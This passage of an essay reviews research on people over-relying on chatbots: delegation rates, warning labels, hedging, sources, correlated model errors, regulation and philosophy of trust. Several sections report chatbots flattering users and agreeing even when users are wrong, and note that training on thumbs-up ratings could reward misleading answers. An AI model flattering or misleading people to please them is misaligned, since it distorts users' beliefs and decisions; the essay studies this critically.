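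### Handing over judgement in real conversations

Some people ask chatbots to make decisions for them that can't be settled by looking up facts. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed conversations where the issue didn't arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several measures. No researcher read individual conversations without permission.

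One measure was how far a user delegated value judgements. Occasionally asking for Claude's opinion counted as mild, and systematically leaving moral judgements to it counted as severe. Another measure covered decisions and actions, such as repeatedly asking what to write to a partner and sending the reply as it stood. Sharma and colleagues also rated dependency, meaning how far a user seemed to need Claude in order to function. They rated emotional attachment separately, much as the LLM-D12 separates its two kinds of dependency, and severe attachment was about twice as common as severe dependency. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the researchers, gives these approximate rates:

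| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegating decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The rates of severe cases are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as a match. Because severe cases are so rare, a few such disagreements could change their rate a lot.

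The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. Sharma and colleagues rated about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health, as having at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The figure for software development was below 1%.

In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements and regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings, presumably because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false. Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings alone could therefore make the problem worse.

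These conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that isn't evidence that individual users became more dependent, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and didn't follow people over time. Different people may have started using Claude or rating its answers, and existing users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

### Chatbots as the only source

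The rates also don't show how many people depend on a chatbot, because they count conversations. Suppose one user in 1,000 is severely dependent and has ten times as many conversations as everyone else. If all of that user's conversations showed severe dependence, the rate would be about 1%. If only one in 100 did, it would be about 0.01%, even though the number of dependent people is the same.

Surveys can count the people who depend completely on chatbots, but only with questions about more than use. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later saw a provider, so at most about 42% had the chatbot as their only source. The real share is probably lower because some of them will have looked at a website or asked a friend. The three in four ChatGPT users who don't say they click through to links may still check answers by searching separately or asking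 someone who knows. Neither figure covers legal questions, for which people without a lawyer may have few other sources of advice.

Surveys and usage records are also poor at detecting skill loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire new skills, but only in small groups. A company's records could show Maya answering more questions every month without revealing that she could no longer answer them alone.

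### Calculators and satellite navigation

Many worries about earlier technologies seem to have been exaggerated. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the evidence on AI and skill loss against a large body of meta-analyses of previous technologies, which combine the results of many studies and mostly contradict such worries. It concludes that people working with AI are often more capable, while the field evidence that they become less capable without it is still limited and contested.

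Losing a skill can also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't think this person has lost any power over her life, because she can still get where she wants to go. In their view, losing a skill matters when a person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them.

The comparison works best for tasks that a chatbot does almost perfectly. Someone who forgets how to do long division loses little, because a calculator is almost never wrong. The same could be true of Sam, who uses a chatbot only for punctuation. The comparison works less well for Maya, who needs her knowledge of medicines to notice when the chatbot is wrong. She may also never hear what happened to a patient who went home with the wrong advice, whereas a driver whose satellite navigation sends her down a closed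 road finds out when she gets there.

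## What has been tried to reduce excessive reliance

Most remedies researchers have tested change what the user sees, for example by adding a warning, a confidence score or a link to a source. Others make the user do some work before seeing the answer, bring in a second system or change the model itself. With a good remedy, the additional wrong answers people reject outnumber the additional right ones. A user who ignored everything a chatbot said would never over-rely on it, but would also get no use out of it.

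In several of these experiments, the AI was wrong half the time, so the results may differ for a more accurate chatbot.

### Warning labels

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, put labels on a chatbot they had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life with the chatbot. One group saw no label, and the others saw one in a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest label stated only that the chatbot was an AI. A stronger one added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

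The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones made participants trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). No banner clearly changed how right participants thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a flattering chatbot but don't reliably reduce its influence. The labels may still have reduced it a little. For the two stronger banners, the estimated reductions in participants' belief that they were in the right were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much smaller than the 0.11 for objectivity. The confidence intervals extended to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest.

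Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would also have discouraged people from taking good advice. It also didn't test the more familiar warning that a chatbot may make mistakes, which might work better because a claim about ibuprofen is easier to doubt than praise for one's own conduct. But a permanent label appears above right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help Nora tell them apart.

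### Expressing uncertainty

A chatbot can instead express doubt about particular answers. Kim, Liao and Vorvoreanu tested this in an experiment, published in 2024, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. Some answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" for another.

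Participants who saw no such phrases agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With the first-person phrases, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Half of the AI's answers were right, so accuracy could rise only if the extra rejections were mainly of wrong answers. The impersonal phrases had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

The first-person phrases also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them. Participants without AI did at least as well, getting 74.2% right, mostly by searching the web.

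Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers beginning "I'm quite sure it's" 92% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. People will reject almost any answer that starts with such strong doubt, even if it is right.

Hedging therefore helps only if the model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users accept 90% of its plain answers and 50% of its hedged ones. A selective version hedges 15 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones:

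| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Selective hedging | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Hedging every answer | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |

Hedging everything stops users from accepting two more wrong answers than selective hedging does, but they also lose 28 more right ones.

Developers can also show uncertainty as a number or a colour, and can do so separately for each part of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three such displays with a plain answer. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions, and the AI was wrong on four. One display gave a single score for the whole answer. Another was a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument. The third shaded individual words red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

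No display clearly improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% for the plain answer to 73.0%. Agreement rose from about 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from about 52% to 57% when it was wrong, though the paper's table gives a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%. So the shading seems to have increased reliance in general without improving calibration.

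Participants who saw the diagram clicked on a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for the plain answer, and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking.

The scores themselves were part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good scores, because they wanted to reproduce current methods, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. A word's probability is also a poor guide to truth, since a word can be improbable just because several others would fit equally well. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends expressing uncertainty in the first person, but it warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

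### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether it helps to give reasons for an answer or links to sources. They asked 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong:

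| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Only adding sources raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

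The better format depends on how often the chatbot is right. With Theta, sources alone led to about 53% correct final answers, compared with 52% for sources with an explanation. If people accepted the same shares of answers from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, sources with an explanation would lead to 74% correct, compared with 69% for sources alone. The two formats would do equally well with a chatbot that was right about 57% of the time.

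For questions such as Nora's, accepting a wrong answer may do more harm than missing a right one. With the chatbot that is right 90% of the time, adding explanations to the sources would lead people to accept about 5.9 more right answers and 0.9 more wrong ones per 100 answers. Sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as missing a right one, which is plausible for questions about bleeding risk but not for trivia.

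Most of the benefit can't have come from reading the sources, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they saw links but didn't open any, though people who open sources may also be more careful in other ways. All the links were real and most led to accurate pages, which is better than users can expect from many chatbots.

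Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

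There is limited evidence that contradictions in an explanation help people reject wrong answers. Only three wrong answers had contradictory explanations, and the researchers hadn't varied the contradictions on purpose, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so it's unknown whether highlighting one would make people reject a right answer. People still accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten when the explanation was contradictory.

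Sources may help more if users don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents that they could open in the same window. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest only the verdict and a certainty score.

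Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation clearly changed this. But participants checked less when they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Perhaps people saw less need to read the evidence once an explanation had summarized it.

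People used a much smaller share of the wrong verdicts than in the Theta experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Participants could reject a verdict by choosing to do more research, without having to do any. Every group also had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same experiment, so it adds no independent support.

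### Several answers to the same question

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Showing users several answers at once could reveal this. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question, with and without colours marking the similarities. Participants then filled in Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire. The researchers found no statistically significant effects, though with only 19 people they could have missed small or moderate ones.

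In interviews, some participants said they compared the answers and took agreement as a sign of accuracy. One thought that varied answers showed that the model was knowledgeable, so showing multiple answers could also increase trust for a bad reason.

Agreement among answers can also mislead. One question was a logic puzzle about three women, in which Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa, who has a brother, is the youngest in hers. The puzzle asks who has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in one set began by naming Keira, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong. Some of those answers later contradicted themselves, which a careful reader could have noticed.

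### Making the user think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was not a chatbot, picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, making their own choice or waiting 30 seconds.

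When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who had to make one of these efforts followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. But people working without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the extra effort removed only part of the harm.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with the extra effort (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy on the questions with correct suggestions fell from about 72% to about 67%. The extra effort therefore seems to have made people reject some correct suggestions too, which cancelled out most of the gain from rejecting wrong ones.

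Participants rated the system as more complex when it demanded effort (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Their trust and their wish to use it again were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. With the delay, someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would also spend ten minutes a day waiting, mostly for answers that were right or didn't matter much. A delay makes more sense for questions where a wrong answer could do harm, such as those about medicines, than for minor ones about punctuation.

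Answering first is also of little use to someone like Nora, who could only guess, though it suits people with some training, like Maya. GPT Tutor used a related approach, giving students hints instead of answers, but its trial measured learning, not whether students accepted wrong answers.

### A second system that corrects the adviser

If the user can't judge the advice, another system could check it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a human adviser. The 157 participants played students who were planning their courses and couldn't check the advice themselves. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake, either because the adviser had asked it to check or because it monitored the conversation automatically. In a version without AI, the adviser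 found the mistake by consulting a rule book. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the adviser again, even though the mistake was corrected. Their trust in the AI assistant that caught the mistake did not rise correspondingly. It also made no clear difference whether the adviser asked the assistant for help or the assistant stepped in by itself, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects.

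This result suggests that people may trust an adviser who admits and corrects mistakes less than one whose mistakes nobody catches. It doesn't show whether a second system would reduce over-reliance on a chatbot, because the adviser was a person, the assistant was always right, and participants never had to decide whether to accept wrong advice.

A real second system would also make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and a checking system flags 7 of them along with 5 of the 90 right ones. If the system replaced every flagged answer with the opposite one, it would correct 7 errors and create 5, so the total would fall only from 10 to 8. It would do better to send the user to a pharmacist for the 12 flagged answers. But 3 wrong answers would remain unflagged, and the user might trust those more because they passed the check. A checking system trained on much the same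 text as the chatbot might also make the same errors and so fail to flag them.

### Training and testing the model

Developers can also train a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, a behavior Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward. This protects even users who never check answers, but they lose some right ones. On the AA-Omniscience test, someone who accepted every full answer would get about 9 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions from Gemini 4 Carbon than from Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon would serve that person better if a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show the effect of any particular training method.

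Declining to answer is less useful against flattery, since a chatbot can mislead someone about a quarrel without stating a false fact. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that models could present several perspectives or ask questions that help users reason through the situation, instead of immediately taking their side.

Before releasing a model, a developer could measure over-reliance by showing people a mix of its right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept. Error rates alone don't show how many errors users would notice. These tests need real people because simulated users have been poor substitutes.

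### Terms of use and the EU AI Act

Some providers make users responsible for checking output. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and told them not to rely on it as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Such terms probably change behaviour very little, because few people read them closely and even a banner in plain view had little effect in the flattery experiment.

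A duty to verify is reasonable for a lawyer, who can look up a case in minutes. But if Nora can't reach a professional to ask about her medicines, she can comply only by not using the answer, which the chatbot gives her anyway. The duty may also help the provider argue that any harm was her own fault, though how far a court would accept that depends on the country's consumer law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or override that output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

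These rules don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

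An ordinary chatbot isn't normally high-risk under the Act, because that classification depends mainly on the provider's intended purpose for the system. If a hospital used a high-risk system to recommend doses, a pharmacist with reference books and the authority to overrule it could oversee it, but Nora has no such person at home. The Act does require providers to make sure chatbot users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but a label with only that information had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

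## Whether depending completely on a chatbot can be reasonable

Everyone depends on people whose reasons they can't judge. Nora takes sertraline although she couldn't assess the trials behind it. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that believing experts in this way is rational and that refusing to is often irrational. If so, it might also be reasonable to depend on a chatbot that is right as often as an expert.

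### Deferring to someone who knows more

Suppose an expert has good evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. The layperson may still have good reason to think that the expert has good evidence, for instance because she knows he has studied the subject for years. Hardwig thinks this is enough to make her belief in the claim rational, even if she could never do the research herself or understand its results. Otherwise, most of what people believe in a complex society would be irrational. A person who insisted on working everything out for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig even says that a patient shouldn't diagnose herself after reading a little about her problem.

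Hardwig's expert has earned deference through long and systematic inquiry, which a chatbot hasn't done. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) similarly objects that solving problems somewhat as people do doesn't make an AI system an expert.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out an argument for complete deference based only on a source's track record. If the source is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right most often if you replace your own reasons with its answer, and mixing in your own opinion risks making you less accurate. Lange eventually rejects this view, but it is the strongest argument for depending on a chatbot when you can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

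### When overriding the chatbot pays

Suppose Nora and a chatbot answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines. The chatbot gets 90 right and she gets 60 right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. They disagree on 42 questions. The chatbot is right on 36 of these (0.9 × 0.4 × 100) and Nora on 6 (0.1 × 0.6 × 100). Her score depends on what she does when they disagree:

| What Nora does on the 42 disagreements | Right out of 100 |
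|---|---|
| Always follows the chatbot | 90 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 60 |
| Tosses a coin | 75 |
| Overrides 4 of its 6 wrong answers and 6 of its 36 right ones | 88 |
| Overrides 3 of its 6 wrong answers and 3 of its 36 right ones | 90 |
| Overrides 5 of its 6 wrong answers and 3 of its 36 right ones | 92 |

In the fourth row, Nora is four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, which is fairly good judgement, but she still does worse than if she had always followed the chatbot. To gain by overriding, she has to be more than six times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the chatbot's accuracy is *a* and hers is *u*, the ratio has to exceed

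*a*(1 − *u*) ÷ ((1 − *a*)*u*).

With a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, the threshold rises to about 33. It also rises if Nora and the chatbot tend to get the same questions wrong. If she correctly answered only 3 of the 10 questions the chatbot got wrong, but still 60 overall, she would need a ratio above 11.

Across all the answers of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, not only the disagreements, people must be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to do better than if they accepted every answer. With the fictional model Theta, people who saw sources were only 1.2 times as likely. People may do better on ordinary questions than on Theta's difficult ones, but they would have to do far better to reach 9.

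In this calculation, both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If following a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold on disagreements would fall from 6 to 0.6, and Nora should reject the chatbot's answer whenever she disagreed with it. Her question about ibuprofen may be such a case, because if she rejected a right answer, she could take paracetamol instead.

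The calculation also compares the chatbot only with Nora's own opinion, so it gives her no reason to prefer the chatbot to a pharmacist or to skip a check worth making.

### People who override better advice

Experiments suggest that people often lose accuracy this way. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

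When the AI was better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). When people were better, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). Two of the tasks show the difference:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In the hotel review task, people scored four points below the 73% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer, so they must have lost those points by overriding the AI.

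Most of those systems weren't chatbots, but later work on generative AI has similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

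These averages support deferring to an AI when the user knows it is better at the task. Participants in experiments often don't know whether it is, and Nora doesn't know either.

### Knowing whether the chatbot is an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had made laypeople's trust in experts too blind. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree. Some of them work much less well for chatbots:

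| Evidence | For a human expert | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and her rival can't | It can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection |
| Agreement | Other experts reached the same view at least partly independently | Another chatbot may make the same errors |
| Appraisals | Qualifications and the opinions of other experts | Test scores, which may not predict how well users do |
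| Interests | Who pays the expert | What the provider gains from the answer |
| Track record | Earlier answers that turned out to be right | Published tests and the user's own experience |

Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply is a doubtful sign of expertise because skilled debaters can produce one without knowing more. Such a reply is almost useless as a sign of expertise when it comes from a chatbot.

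He thought track records might be the best evidence. A novice can't assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but on the day she can look up and see whether it was right. Sam's experience with punctuation is similar because he can see the result. Nora seldom finds out whether advice about medicines was right, so her experience with the chatbot is poor evidence of its reliability.

But the same objection applies to human experts, and chatbots have one advantage over them. Testers can put thousands of questions to a model and publish its error rate, while Nora has no such figure for her pharmacist. A published figure would help her a great deal if the test used questions like hers and the version of the chatbot she uses.

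### Errors that many users share

A pharmacist who is wrong about a drug combination misleads only her own customers, but the same error built into a chatbot could mislead everyone who asks about it. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the combination. If each consults a different pharmacist and one pharmacist in ten is wrong, about 1,000 people get bad advice, and some will find out when they talk to the other 9,000. If they all use one chatbot and it is wrong about the combination, all 10,000 may get the same bad advice, with nobody to contradict it.

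Using several chatbots helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

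In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

This weakens Goldman's second kind of evidence. He points out that a follower who believes whatever a guru believes adds nothing to the guru's opinion. Suppose Nora asks two chatbots a yes-or-no question and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time (81 ÷ 82). If the second is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, the figure is 94.4% (85 ÷ 90). Asking both still helps, but an answer they agree on is more than four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were independent.

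One reply comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), which argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we compare them with. Two models that learned nothing from each other would still both fail on hard questions. This changes how we explain the shared errors, but it doesn't make Nora's second opinion more useful.

The better reply is that shared errors don't make any one user less accurate. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, so is Nora when she follows it, however many others do the same. The harm is collective. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judgements would. So it can be reasonable for Nora to depend on the chatbot even if it would be bad for everybody to do so. A shared error may also be easier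 to correct, because the provider can fix it for all users at once if somebody outside the system notices it.

Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy a chatbot than Nora does.

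### Changing models and the provider's interests

A track record applies to a particular model, and a provider can replace that model without changing the chatbot's name or interface. Suppose Nora has had 1,000 answers from a model that was wrong 3% of the time, and its replacement is wrong 10% of the time on her kind of question. After 50 more answers, the error rate she calculated from all 1,050 would be only 3.3%, even if she had noticed every mistake.

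New models usually do better on tests, so replacing a chatbot's model is more likely to help a user than harm her. People accept similar changes elsewhere, such as a new pharmacist at the local shop, although the new pharmacist has passed the same exams and customers can see that she is new. A model with a better average score can still be worse in one subject. A user who relies on a chatbot for something important could occasionally ask it a few questions with known answers, which would catch a large decline but probably miss a small one.

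Hardwig allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or who won't admit a mistake. He thought such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for other experts, who can test the argument itself. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

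A chatbot's provider probably gains nothing by telling Nora that ibuprofen is safe, but it does gain if she comes back. People say they are more willing to return to a chatbot that agrees with them and less willing to use one that expresses doubt. The provider's interest in keeping users could therefore affect answers on any subject.

Lange counts it in AI's favour that it works without the social and economic pressures on human experts. That is true of the program while it runs, but the company that trains it is under plenty of commercial pressure. A stronger argument for trusting chatbots is that we still believe pharmacists even though they sell medicines. A commercial interest is a reason to look for independent tests and to be warier when the answer is what the user hoped to hear.

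### Who answers for the advice, and what happens without it

If a pharmacist gives Nora dangerous advice, Nora can complain or sue, and the pharmacist may lose her licence. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and its provider may have told users in its terms to check the output. In *Conversing with chatbots*, Kern (2025) reports that the psychologist Fanny Lalot wants laws that hold developers responsible. Lalot also suggests that chatbots should show their sources and tell users when they lack information.

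Accountability doesn't make any particular answer correct. If an unaccountable chatbot is right 98% of the time and an accountable adviser 90%, Nora is less likely to be harmed if she follows the chatbot. But accountability also gives her some evidence of reliability, because an adviser who could lose their livelihood has a reason to be careful. With a chatbot, Nora lacks this evidence and needs more from tests. If something goes wrong, she may also have to bear the whole loss.

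The last objection is that the service may fail and leave a user who depends on it completely with no fallback. People depend on electricity in much the same way. Hospitals keep generators in case the power fails, but most homes don't because they can manage for a few hours. Whether a chatbot user needs a fallback similarly depends on what she would have to do without the chatbot, and how soon. If the chatbot fails, Sam can send an email with a misplaced comma, but someone who uses it to work out a child's dose of medicine should at least keep a pharmacist's number, which means she no longer depends on the chatbot completely, even if she never calls.

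### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Some philosophers think that nobody can trust a chatbot, however reliable it is. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Trusting a person means depending on her good will, so she can betray you, whereas something you merely rely on can only disappoint you. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

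In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe philosophers' argument that we can rely on AI, as we rely on a chair, but cannot trust it in the full sense. On this view, full trust requires a party that can act out of good will or respond to its commitments, and AI has no such motives. Talk of trusting AI is therefore a mistake, and perhaps a dangerous one.

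Everett and colleagues reply that people may still treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they should. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People also judge AI by whether it seems ethical and sincere, not only by how well it performs. In the experiment Kern describes, participants attributed competence and integrity to an imaginary chatbot itself as well as to the company behind it. Lalot can imagine people feeling betrayed by a chatbot's bad advice, but says researchers don't yet know whether they do.

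This evidence shows that people's attitudes to AI resemble trust, but people can have such an attitude towards something that doesn't deserve it. For example, a person might feel betrayed by a horoscope. The philosophers could therefore accept all these findings and still conclude that many users misunderstand what a chatbot is.

The dispute also depends on how trust is defined. Lee and See's definition doesn't require good will, so Nora can trust a chatbot in their sense. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, which makes chatbots, take a similar approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They argue that an AI system can give justified answers without understanding the truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

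If Baier's distinction applies, it removes one reason for depending on a chatbot. Nora may believe her doctor partly because the doctor cares what happens to her and would call her after noticing a mistake. She can't reasonably expect that of a chatbot just because it sounds kind. Her reasons for depending on it have to be its reliability and what she can do if it is wrong. She could still trust the chatbot's provider in Baier's sense, because a company consists of people who can make and break commitments.

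### Reciprocity when one party has nothing at stake

Economists often measure trust with a game in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. If a person returns a fair share when she could have kept everything, she gives up something she wanted, which is some evidence that she is trustworthy. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A chatbot that returns half the money hasn't given up anything it wanted, so the other player learns how it tends to play but not whether it has good will.

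The same is true of medical advice. Nora risks a stomach bleed, and her pharmacist risks her own reputation and perhaps her licence. The chatbot risks nothing, so the vulnerability between it and Nora isn't mutual. But its provider receives Nora's money or data and may lose her as a customer if the answers are bad. That is a kind of reciprocity, but it is weak when she can't recognise a bad answer. Otherwise, reciprocity with a chatbot can only mean that it responds when she writes to it, as some of the questionnaire items on reciprocity suggest.

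### What "completely" covers

A person can depend completely on a chatbot for one answer. Suppose Nora is at a bus stop abroad and photographs a notice she can't read. According to the chatbot's translation, the last bus leaves from across the road. Nobody is around to ask, and she has to choose which side to wait on. Following the chatbot is reasonable, since her only alternative is to guess.

Lange's own proposal is helpful for single answers. He thinks a user should treat a reliable system's output as a strong reason to add to her own, and should defer unless at least one of four conditions holds:

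- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't consider.

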